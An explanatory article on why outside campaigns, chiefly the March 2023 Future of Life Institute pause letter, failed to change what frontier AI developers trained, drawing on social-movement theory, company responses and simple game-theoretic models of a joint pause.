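# Outside campaigns that failed to change frontier AI developers' conduct

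## What counts as leverage over an AI developer, and as failure

Since 2023, people outside the leading artificial intelligence companies have tried to change what those companies build, release and sell. They have written open letters, marched, blocked office entrances and publicly criticised company policies, but the companies have mostly carried on as before. The three cases below are the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, the street protests by groups that want developers to pause or stop, and the criticism of OpenAI in January 2024 for dropping a ban on military use from its rules for customers.

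An outside campaign is an organised attempt to change a company's conduct by people who neither work for the company nor regulate it. Conduct means what the company trains, releases, sells or forbids. It excludes what the company says, because a company can answer a campaign with a sympathetic statement and change nothing else.

### The developers and the parties they depend on

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American and British companies usually included are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They produce a model through a training run, in which software running on thousands of specialised chips spends weeks or months adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers to fit its training data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Outside estimates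 put the largest runs of 2023 at around 10^25 FLOP. Larger runs cost more and have tended to produce more capable models, so campaigners who fear such models often target the runs.

Training a frontier model takes a lot of money. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars from outside investors, who could decline to invest again. Google and Meta can pay for their models out of advertising revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a campaign aimed at shareholders has much less leverage there. Most developers also buy chips designed by Nvidia and rent data centres from cloud companies, though Google designs some of its own chips. Some suppliers are also investors. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Suppliers that profit from a developer's growth are unlikely to help a campaign slow it.

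Customers range from individual subscribers to large corporations and government departments. Governments can also legislate, restrict chip exports, and investigate. Losing research staff hurts a developer too, because few people have trained a model at this scale and rivals bid for them. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Most people who sign a petition or protest outside an office have nothing comparable to withhold.

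### Disruption cost and concession cost

In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, the opening chapter of a book on the American civil rights movement, the political scientist Joseph Luders (2010) asked why the targets of a movement give in to its demands. He looked for the answer in the target's losses, whereas much earlier research had looked at the movement's size or choice of tactics. He distinguished two kinds of loss. Disruption cost is what a campaign makes the target lose if it refuses: customers, staff, contracts, time, reputation or legal freedom. Concession cost is what the target would lose by granting the demand. In the book's *Conclusion*, Luders (2010) argued that the relative size of the two generally predicts the target's response.

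Leverage is the ability to make refusing a demand more harmful to the target than giving in. A campaign can therefore do a company real harm and still have no leverage over it, if giving in would harm the company more. Some writers instead use the word for the harm that disruption causes alone.

The simple rule that a target concedes when disruption costs exceed concession costs leaves out what happens when both are high or both are low. *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio's study of the Northern Ireland government's response to the civil rights protests of 1968, sets out Luders's four predictions. A target with high disruption costs and low concession costs accommodates the movement. One with low disruption costs and high concession costs resists. If both are high, the target vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it conforms to local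 custom, which for a company might mean doing what its competitors do.

The campaign against segregated lunch counters in the American South shows how the mechanism works on businesses. Department and dime stores invited black customers to shop but refused them a seat at the counter. In February 1960, black college students began occupying the seats. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, pointed out that the stores depended partly on black customers, and that a conflict downtown could also keep white shoppers away. The historian Kevin Young, in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, likewise attributed the movement's victories to the direct harm boycotts did to white business owners' interests.

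Most southern whites had less to lose from desegregation than the ferocity of the opposition suggested. Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, argued that most of them preferred segregation but relatively few drew significant benefits from it. The main risk for a shopkeeper was that white customers might boycott a store that desegregated, and a store that moved alone would stand out. Biggs and Andrews report that in Austin the managers of two national chains, Woolworths and Kress, refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. In Nashville, the first city in the 1960 wave to give way, six stores desegregated their counters at the same time. Concession cost therefore depends partly on whether competitors make the same concession, which matters in AI because developers race one another.

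As an example with invented numbers, suppose a campaign asks a developer to hold back its next model for six months. Refusing would cost the company $60 million: $20 million from the one per cent of subscribers who cancel in protest, $30 million to replace ten researchers who resign, and $10 million from a contract that falls through. But the delay would send $500 million of sales to rivals, so the company refuses. The same campaign would have a better chance if its demand cost the company less to meet or if rivals delayed as well.

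| Demand (all figures invented) | Cost of refusing | Cost of granting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the next model six months, alone | $60m | $500m | Refuse |
| Delay it six months, with every rival delaying too | $60m | $40m | Grant |
| Publish safety test results before each release | $60m | $15m | Grant |

These figures assume that the losses are certain, but managers usually have to decide while the cancellations and resignations are still threats. A campaign's leverage therefore depends on how credible the threats are as well as how large the losses would be. If managers put the chance of those losses at one in five, the expected cost of refusing is only $12 million, which is too little to win even the publication of test results.

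Real targets do not always make this calculation. Turner and De Fazio's main criticism of Luders is that he neglects ideology and emotion, and their best evidence is William Craig, Northern Ireland's Minister of Home Affairs. Craig was caught between loyalist supporters and increasingly disruptive marches, so on Luders's account he should have vacillated. Instead he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post over it, and went on opposing the movement for years. The criticism also applies to AI companies, perhaps more strongly. King (2011) noted that corporations leave decisions to a few elite managers, whereas states spread them more widely. If some of the few people who decide believe that building advanced AI is a mission, a loss that would move an ordinary firm may not move them. A manager who privately agrees with the campaigners may give way over a smaller loss.

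### Who can leave and who can only speak

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain who has leverage over an AI developer. When an organisation is getting worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the organisation knows that the person complaining could leave. An engineer who objects to a contract can threaten to resign, and a business customer can threaten not to renew, but someone who has never worked for the company or bought anything from it can only complain.

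Biggs and Andrews similarly limited their own findings, concluding that disruptive protest will have less effect where it is hard to see and where the target does not depend on the people behind the movement. Students could hurt a store by protesting at its lunch counter because the store wanted their families' business.

Exit is also less suited to demanding an industry-wide pause. Hirschman observed that when every firm in an industry has the same fault, dissatisfied customers may circulate among them, each firm gaining what another loses. A subscriber who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic or Google costs OpenAI some money but does not reduce the total amount of frontier training. Exit is better suited to a demand that one company can meet and its rivals already meet.

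Strangers to a company can influence it, but only through someone who isn't a stranger to it. In "Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience" (1997), Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers attend to a group according to how many of three attributes they believe it has. Power is the group's ability to make the company do something it otherwise would not. Legitimacy is a general perception that the group's claim is proper. Urgency means that the claim is both time-sensitive and critically important to the group. A group with urgency alone is a nuisance that managers can ignore. They call a group with an urgent and legitimate claim but no power "dependent", because it needs a more powerful party to take up its cause.

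That description fits many AI campaigners, who may include eminent scientists and regard the matter as extremely urgent. They can gain leverage through parties who already have it, such as a legislator, a large customer or the company's own researchers. But the model is about attention, and attention does not guarantee concession. A chief executive may meet the campaigners, take them seriously, and still find the demand too expensive.

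### Four tests for judging a campaign

To judge whether a campaign failed, one must first know what it asked for and by when. Observers can tell when a demand that a company stop a particular activity by a particular date has failed, but not when a demand that it behave more responsibly has. Turner and De Fazio recount that Luders also insisted on treating a movement's demands separately, because each burdens the target differently. The Northern Ireland marchers, for example, wanted fair access to public housing and equal votes in local elections, and a government could find one much easier to grant than the other.

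The next test is what the developer did in response, and partial concessions are the hardest responses to judge. In November 1968, seven weeks after police batons at a march in Derry made international news, the Northern Ireland government announced a Five-Point Plan. It promised fairer allocation of housing and an ombudsman, and it abolished the extra votes that companies held, but it stopped short of universal suffrage in local elections, a central demand. The plan split the movement. The moderate wing called a truce, while a more radical student group planned another march. When an AI developer responds to criticism with a new advisory committee or a reworded policy, the response calls for similar scrutiny, based on what the developer now does differently from what it would have done under the old arrangement.

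It is harder to settle whether the developer would have done it anyway. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* notes that scholars have long complained that there are few systematic explanations of how movements change society. Amenta and colleagues (2010) counted 45 journal articles on the political consequences of movements published between 2001 and 2009, but according to Biggs and Andrews, two-thirds of the studies in that review examined movement organisations without considering protest.

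Biggs and Andrews's study shows what a good answer requires. They assembled data on 334 southern cities, of which 66 had sit-ins between February and mid-April 1960 and 90 had desegregated at least one lunch counter by the end of 1961. Cities with sit-ins desegregated far more often. As they acknowledge, that alone proved little, since students might have protested mainly where segregation was already weak. So they adjusted for the strength of local movement organisations, white voters' support for segregation, black incomes and other factors. A sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by about five. Because odds are not probabilities, this would raise a city's chance from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent, not 50. The estimate held up in most of their checks, although it fell to 2.8 and just missed conventional statistical significance when they left out one measure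 of black employment.

Researchers cannot repeat that exercise with frontier developers because there are only a handful of them. They can instead check whether a decision came soon after the pressure and before any other plausible cause, whether rivals that faced no campaign made the same change, and whether internal records show managers weighing the campaign. Turner and De Fazio could read cabinet minutes in which British ministers pressed Craig on voting rights and cited public feeling after the televised violence in Derry. AI companies seldom publish such records, so conclusions about their motives will usually be less secure.

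The last outcome to consider is change elsewhere, in public opinion, in law or at other companies. Some southern cities, including Orlando and Fredericksburg, desegregated lunch counters after minimal protest of their own but with protests nearby. Biggs and Andrews also cite Samuel Cohn's study of French coal miners, which found that failed strikes, under some circumstances, raised average wages in the same district. Looking only at the mine on strike would miss that gain. Effects elsewhere can also work against the campaigners. Biggs and Andrews report McAdam and Su's finding that large and disruptive demonstrations against the Vietnam War drew attention in Congress but reduced voting for peace.

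An unmet demand is good evidence that a campaign failed to get what it asked for from that company by that date, but weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. It may have influenced a legislature or a competitor, or made the company's next step more cautious than it would have been. But nearly any failed campaign can claim to have raised awareness, and that claim is credible only if someone can identify the opinion or law that changed and give a reason to connect the change to the campaign.

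The opposite mistake is to credit a campaign with whatever the company later does. Years after campaigners asked for a halt, a developer may stop a training run because an accident frightened its managers, a regulator intervened or a large customer complained. The campaign may have helped cause any of these, for instance by persuading the regulator, but showing this requires evidence beyond the order of events, such as an official who cites the campaign or an employee who resigned over its demand.

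## The 2023 pause letter: its demand and the developers' response

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. No frontier developer announced a pause, and Google continued developing its next flagship model during those six months.

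The letter is dated 22 March, but GBH (2023) reported its publication on Wednesday 29 March. The institute counted the six months from the printed date, so they ended on 22 September.

### What the institute asked for

The main demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was a pause that would begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could go on selling the models they already had, and most AI research could continue.

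The institute also wanted developers to help governments set up regulators, track large computing facilities, label AI-generated content and make companies liable for harm. Unlike the pause, those requests were too open-ended for anyone to judge by September whether developers had met them.

The institute based part of its argument on OpenAI's statement in February that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. It quoted the passage and replied that the time for such an agreement had come.

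The meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4" was less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. A company knows roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, but can only test the model's abilities afterwards. The pause could then cover every run above some threshold, but the institute did not name one.

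The obvious threshold was GPT-4's training computation, which OpenAI had not published. The Future of Life Institute's April policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, who put the figure at about eight times that of the next closest model, Google's Minerva. Under that threshold, Google could have trained a model with six times Minerva's computation and still complied with the pause. The demand therefore mainly affected OpenAI at first, along with any rival that planned to overtake it in one step.

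Measuring computation also misses some kinds of progress. A company can improve an existing model with better training methods or by connecting it to other software. The institute did not say whether an improved GPT-4 would count as a more powerful system.

Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The April brief suggested that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centres, and that software built into the chips alert regulators to unauthorised large runs. Both measures needed new regulation, so neither could have verified a pause that was supposed to start at once.

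The institute was also inconsistent about when the pause would end. Its FAQ describes a pause of six months, while the brief describes one lasting until laboratories had procedures that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which might have taken years. A developer deciding whether to agree could not tell whether it would lose six months or stop competing indefinitely.

### Who signed, and who did not

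Signature counts vary by source and date. Kahn reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute claimed over 20,000 in its April brief, and a copy of its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), that it generated on 5 May shows 27,565. By August 2026 the counter on the letter's web page stood at 31,810.

Other accounts give totals above 33,000 or even 50,000. The most likely explanation is that they include names the Future of Life Institute had not approved. The institute says that for its open letters it checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review signatures before publishing them. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported more than 30,000 signatures in the letter's first week, well above the institute's own count in May, and unapproved names would also explain that gap. This explanation is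 a guess, but 31,810 is the safest figure because it comes from the institute and excludes at least some of the fake signatures.

Some early signatures in the names of prominent people were fake. The institute had shared the letter with journalists under an embargo, but someone posted it on social media before the institute was ready to check the names. Vice found that people had signed as Altman, as the Chinese president Xi Jinping and as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule were also on the list. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, told Gorrell that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that the institute had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up, and said it had verified the names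 at the top of the list directly.

The genuine signatories near the top of the list included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Three DeepMind research scientists signed, including Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute. According to Vice, nobody from OpenAI signed. Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which is best known for its image generator, signed but then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

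### The developers' replies

OpenAI responded on the day the letter became public. In Wired's article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company was not training GPT-5 and had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety after training it. An early draft of the letter had described GPT-5 as already in training, but the institute removed the phrase from the final version.

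Altman gave a fuller reply on 13 April, by video link to an event at MIT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) quotes him as calling the letter "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He complained about the error in the early draft and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". He also mentioned the six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, though the institute wanted a delay in training the next model, not in releasing a finished one.

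The complaint about technical nuance was partly fair, because the institute had asked for a limit without defining it. Altman also said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out, but he did not offer to stop them. The company had just announced plugins, which let GPT-4 fetch outside information and take actions on a user's behalf. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a critic of the large AI companies, similarly objected that the institute wanted to stop models beyond GPT-4 but had ignored the harm she thought existing ones were already doing.

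Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded on the podcast Hard Fork on 31 March. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reports that it was not clear to him how anyone would carry out such a pause. Asked why he could not just email his engineers, he replied that this would achieve little if others continued developing AI, and that no pause could work without governments. One of his interviewers called it a collective action problem, meaning that everyone might be better off if all the companies stopped, but each would lose by stopping alone.

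Pichai objected to a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops regardless of what its rivals do, but the institute had asked all the key actors to stop together. It had no way of getting them to do so, and Pichai did not propose one. He could have offered a conditional pause, promising that Google would stop if every other major developer credibly did the same. Instead he praised the spirit of the letter, called it a conversation starter and said he favoured regulation.

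Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, declined to comment. Anthropic neither accepted nor rejected the pause. It told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to AI safety, and referred him to something it had already published on the subject.

Executives at smaller AI companies were blunter. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable" (Mollman, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, 2023). Andrew Ng, who ran Landing AI, thought it a terrible idea and said only governments could enforce it, but he opposed government enforcement too. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade (Axios, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

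On 30 May, Altman signed a different letter, a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Its single sentence said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. It contained no request that OpenAI stop or delay anything.

### What the companies did between March and September 2023

Outsiders could not inspect the data centres, so the record of these six months relies heavily on what executives chose to disclose. OpenAI disclosed the most, and The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) covers Altman's statements from April to June. On 16 May he told a United States Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train the model that would become GPT-5 within the next six months. In June he said the company was still looking for the new ideas it needed and had a lot of work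 to do before it could begin.

In February, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had used data on Nvidia's chip sales to claim that GPT-5 was already in training, which Altman later denied. His denials deserve more weight, because he knew what his company was training and repeated the denial before the Senate. But he was talking about GPT-5 and, as SiliconANGLE noted, did not say that OpenAI was pausing work on its other models. His statement in May about the company's plans also cannot establish what it did in August.

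At its developer conference on 10 May, seven weeks into the six months the letter had asked for, Google announced Gemini, a family of models meant to handle images as well as text, and said it was still in training. The Decoder expected Gemini to become Google's most powerful AI system to date later that year. Google had not published the size of the training run and the institute had not set a threshold, so nobody outside Google could show that the run crossed one. Still, Google was training its next flagship to compete with GPT-4, and it did not say it would stop short of GPT-4's level. It released Gemini in December and the largest version, Gemini Ultra, in February 2024.

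In April, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising presentation in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. The presentation shows that Anthropic intended to go well past GPT-4, but not that it began training the model before 22 September. Anthropic may therefore have done nothing during those months that the institute had asked it not to do, though it never presented this as a pause.

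Amazon joined the competition in April, when it announced Titan, its own family of language models. By October, according to Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?*, Meta and Amazon had shifted resources towards AI. The letter would have allowed most of this activity, because it involved products built on existing models or new models weaker than GPT-4. Gizmodo's examples are therefore better evidence that the industry had not slowed than that any particular company had exceeded the institute's limit.

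The institute did not claim to have won a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), published on 21 September, Aguirre accused the companies of recklessly rushing to build more powerful systems and said they could not or would not explain when or how a slowdown might happen. Six months later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He cited their heavy spending on infrastructure for larger runs.

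The fallback demand also failed, since no government imposed a moratorium. At the Senate hearing in May, Senator Cory Booker said that there was no body to enforce a pause and that "nobody's pausing", according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*.

### Musk on both sides

Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had long-standing ties to the institute and gave it $10 million in 2015. According to the institute's FAQ, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits, and the remaining signatories did not help draft it.

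Musk was also about to become a developer. On 18 April, less than three weeks after the letter became public, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, relayed reports that Musk had incorporated a company called X.AI and bought thousands of Nvidia chips to build a language model. The Nevada incorporation was dated 9 March, before the letter's printed date. Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that by July he had launched the company as xAI, with the stated aims of understanding the universe and preventing human extinction.

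Musk's preparations at xAI did not violate the pause as the institute had worded it. A company with no model could hardly train one more powerful than GPT-4 within six months, and xAI did not announce its first, Grok, until November. But a pause would have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model while Musk hired researchers and installed chips. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and by 2023 he was criticising it in public. Competitors therefore had reason to doubt his motives, although there is no direct evidence that he signed to gain time, and he had been warning about AI for years.

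Musk said at a technology conference in Paris on 16 June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record, according to Mollman. Tegmark, too, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies.

### Compliance or catching up

Epoch AI compiles an index that combines results from many tests of AI models. By that index, no released model passed GPT-4 until February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4 came out. Someone looking only at this gap could conclude that the developers had quietly done what the institute asked.

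The timing suggests that something other than the letter kept OpenAI from starting to train GPT-5. The company had finished training GPT-4 at least six months before releasing it, so by September 2022 at the latest, and it had still not started on GPT-5 when the letter became public on 29 March 2023. OpenAI had therefore gone at least half a year without starting the next run before the letter could have had any influence. It is simpler to suppose that the same reasons continued to apply than that the letter replaced them.

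Altman named some of those reasons. OpenAI needed new ideas, and he thought models would soon stop improving mainly by getting bigger. Cost probably mattered too, since training GPT-4 alone reportedly cost $100 million, according to Meyer. OpenAI also had little reason to hurry, because it had the strongest model on the market and plenty of products to build on it.

OpenAI's rivals were behind. If Cottier's estimate was about right, the next closest model had used an eighth as much computation as GPT-4. To pass GPT-4, a rival had to obtain more chips or use them better, then train a model for months and test it before release. A company could have worked on this as fast as possible throughout 2023 and still had nothing better than GPT-4 by September.

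The index also records when companies release models, whereas the institute asked them to stop training. If the developer of the model that passed GPT-4 in February 2024 had tested it for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, training would have finished around August 2023, within the six months of the requested pause. With only three months of testing, training would have finished in November, but a run of several months might still have begun before 22 September. Developers' schedules vary, so this calculation cannot date any particular run, but it shows that developers could have kept training throughout a gap in releases.

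A developer that agreed to the pause had good reason to announce it, because the institute had asked for a public pause and an announcement would have put pressure on competitors. No developer announced one. No evidence has emerged that a company with the chips and a plan ready for a larger training run postponed it because of the letter.

A smaller effect on OpenAI is harder to rule out. Altman's assurance to the Senate ran to mid-November 2023, past the six months the institute had asked for, and it would have been awkward for him to start training GPT-5 before then. The letter and the attention it got may have made him more willing to give that assurance publicly. But he was describing a plan OpenAI already had, and he said in June that the company was nowhere near ready to start.

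## Why the pause letter did not bind the developers

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed competition. He told The Guardian in September 2023 that many corporate leaders he had spoken to privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race that none of them could leave on their own. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave a similar explanation in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. He added that less scrupulous rivals might pull ahead, so one company's sacrifice might not make anyone safer.

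Hendrycks concluded from the companies' history that good intentions would not be enough. Musk helped found OpenAI because he thought Google was neglecting safety, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they thought the same of OpenAI. Each new company then joined the race.

This explains why no company paused alone, but the institute had asked all of them to pause at the same time. Whether a joint pause could have lasted depends on what each company stood to gain by breaking it.

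### The pause as a coordination game

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must either pause or train a larger model. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of this choice, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A pauses, B trains | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A trains, B pauses | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
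| Both train | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by training, whether or not company B pauses. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 4 by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 2 by training and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both train and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Trust does not solve this, because a company certain that its rival will pause still gains by training.

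A government fine on any company that trained during the pause would help. A fine worth more than 1 point would persuade a company to pause if it expected its rival to pause too, and a fine worth more than 2 points would persuade it to pause whatever its rival did. If the government detected only half of the forbidden runs, it would have to double those fines to have the same effect on a company that considers its chance of being caught.

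Companies can sometimes punish each other instead. Suppose the payoffs recur every month and each company can see what the other is doing. A company that cheats gains 1 point in the first month, then loses 1 point in each later month because its rival has resumed training too. In theory, though, a fixed end date undermines this threat. Neither company can be punished after the last month, so both cheat in that month. Since both can foresee that, they have no reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start.

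The stag hunt differs only in that a joint pause is worth 4 to each company and a lone lead 3, perhaps because the managers fear what they are building. A company that is sure its rival will pause now wants to pause too. If p is the probability that B pauses, A can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from training. Pausing is therefore better when p is above two thirds.

That threshold is hard to meet for a company with several rivals. OpenAI faced Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and soon xAI. Suppose the pause would fail if any one rival broke it, and each of the four had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping it. The chance that all four would keep it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which is just below the threshold.

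Verification could solve this problem. Inspections would make each company more confident that the others had stopped. They would also reduce the harm of being wrong, because a company that learned early of a rival's secret training run could restart its own. If early warning raised the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1.5, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one third.

A pause needs a penalty and enough verification to apply it if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but mainly verification if they are in a stag hunt. The letter did not explain how a pause would be verified, and it left enforcement to governments that had no law against large training runs.

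People close to the industry disagreed about the incentives the companies faced. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with people who had signed the letter. One of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, thought a pause unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to keep it, which suggests a stag hunt. Another, the former technology executive Alessandro Perilli, doubted that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in the way. In his view, the companies wanted the lead itself, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

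The executives Tegmark describes could belong in either game, since in both they prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But executives with that preference could have shown it at fairly little risk by offering to pause if their competitors did, and none made that offer. Company lawyers may have worried that an agreement among competitors to hold back products would break competition law, and governments could have held a company to a public promise. Still, an executive risks nothing by expressing sympathy to a campaigner in private, and nobody can check such accounts without names.

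Google's failure to make such an offer is especially hard to reconcile with Tegmark's account, because Google was far enough behind OpenAI that the proposed limit would probably have done little to hold it back.

The same limit gave OpenAI a reason to refuse, because it would have let rivals catch up. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* pointed out that some of those rivals employed people who had signed the letter. Both games in the table treat the companies as equals, which they were not. If OpenAI expected 3 points from a race it was winning and 2 from a pause in which its rivals caught up, it would have refused even a pause it knew everyone would keep. Verifying compliance would not change that decision, though a penalty could.

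Competition therefore explains much of why the developers did not pause, but their silence about a conditional pause suggests that at least some of them did not want a joint pause on the terms offered.

### What the signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for an MIT course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all of those from MIT, 143 early signatories in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

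Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Several did not agree with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed to slow the industry down in some way, or to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

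Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, was more hopeful about influencing the companies. He thought the letter gave them cover to be cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

The study was not peer-reviewed, its participants were self-selected, and about three quarters of those contacted contributed nothing. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was very small and biased. They also asked their questions after the letter had come out and OpenAI and Google had replied, so some signatories may have remembered being less hopeful than they had been.

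Musk and Tegmark both said later that they had not expected the companies to stop. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, told Analytics India Magazine that a six-month pause was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the proposal was meant to make the discussion concrete.

The pause letter's signatories had not committed to any action if the companies refused. The letter did not ask researchers to turn down jobs at companies that kept training, or business customers to delay their contracts. A trade union, by contrast, may demand a ten per cent raise and settle for five, but it can call a strike if the employer offers nothing. When the developers carried on, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter, could turn to governments and the press, but it had no threat to carry out against the companies.

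The supporters' low expectations better explain why the campaign had no next step than why the developers refused. A professor who expected OpenAI to stop had no more to withhold from it than one who did not. If the pause was a stag hunt, in which each company would stop only if it trusted its rivals to stop, public doubts among supporters could also have discouraged that trust. But Musk did not admit his doubts until June, more than two months after the companies had replied.

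### Critics who wanted something else

Some of the letter's harshest critics had themselves warned about large language models. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major about the harms of ever larger models. Within days of the letter, the four published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

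Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But they accused the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, of exaggerating what the models could do and of worrying about imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took data and concentrated power. They wanted laws that forced developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and made them responsible for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, including artists, gig workers and migrants, to have a say. Mitchell separately complained, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

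The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each danger the institute named, they named one they considered more real. The institute feared floods of deliberate propaganda, while Kapoor and Narayanan worried about people trusting careless output. They cited the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41. Like Gebru, they objected that a pause would not affect existing models.

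Kapoor and Narayanan also thought containing the technology would not work. Language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the knowledge was widespread, and a compressed model roughly as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI products the way governments regulate other consumer goods.

Their argument about containment is stronger against a permanent ban than against a six-month pause on building a successor to GPT-4. Only a few companies could train a model of that size in 2023, even though people were running smaller models on their laptops. They also predicted that the letter's exaggerations would probably lead companies to lock down their models even more. OpenAI did keep GPT-4 closed, but it had withheld the details before the letter came out, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July.

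Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, did not sign the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. He still thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay published in TIME on the day the letter became public, he argued that humanity would not get to learn from a failed first attempt at controlling a superhuman intelligence, because everyone would be dead. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

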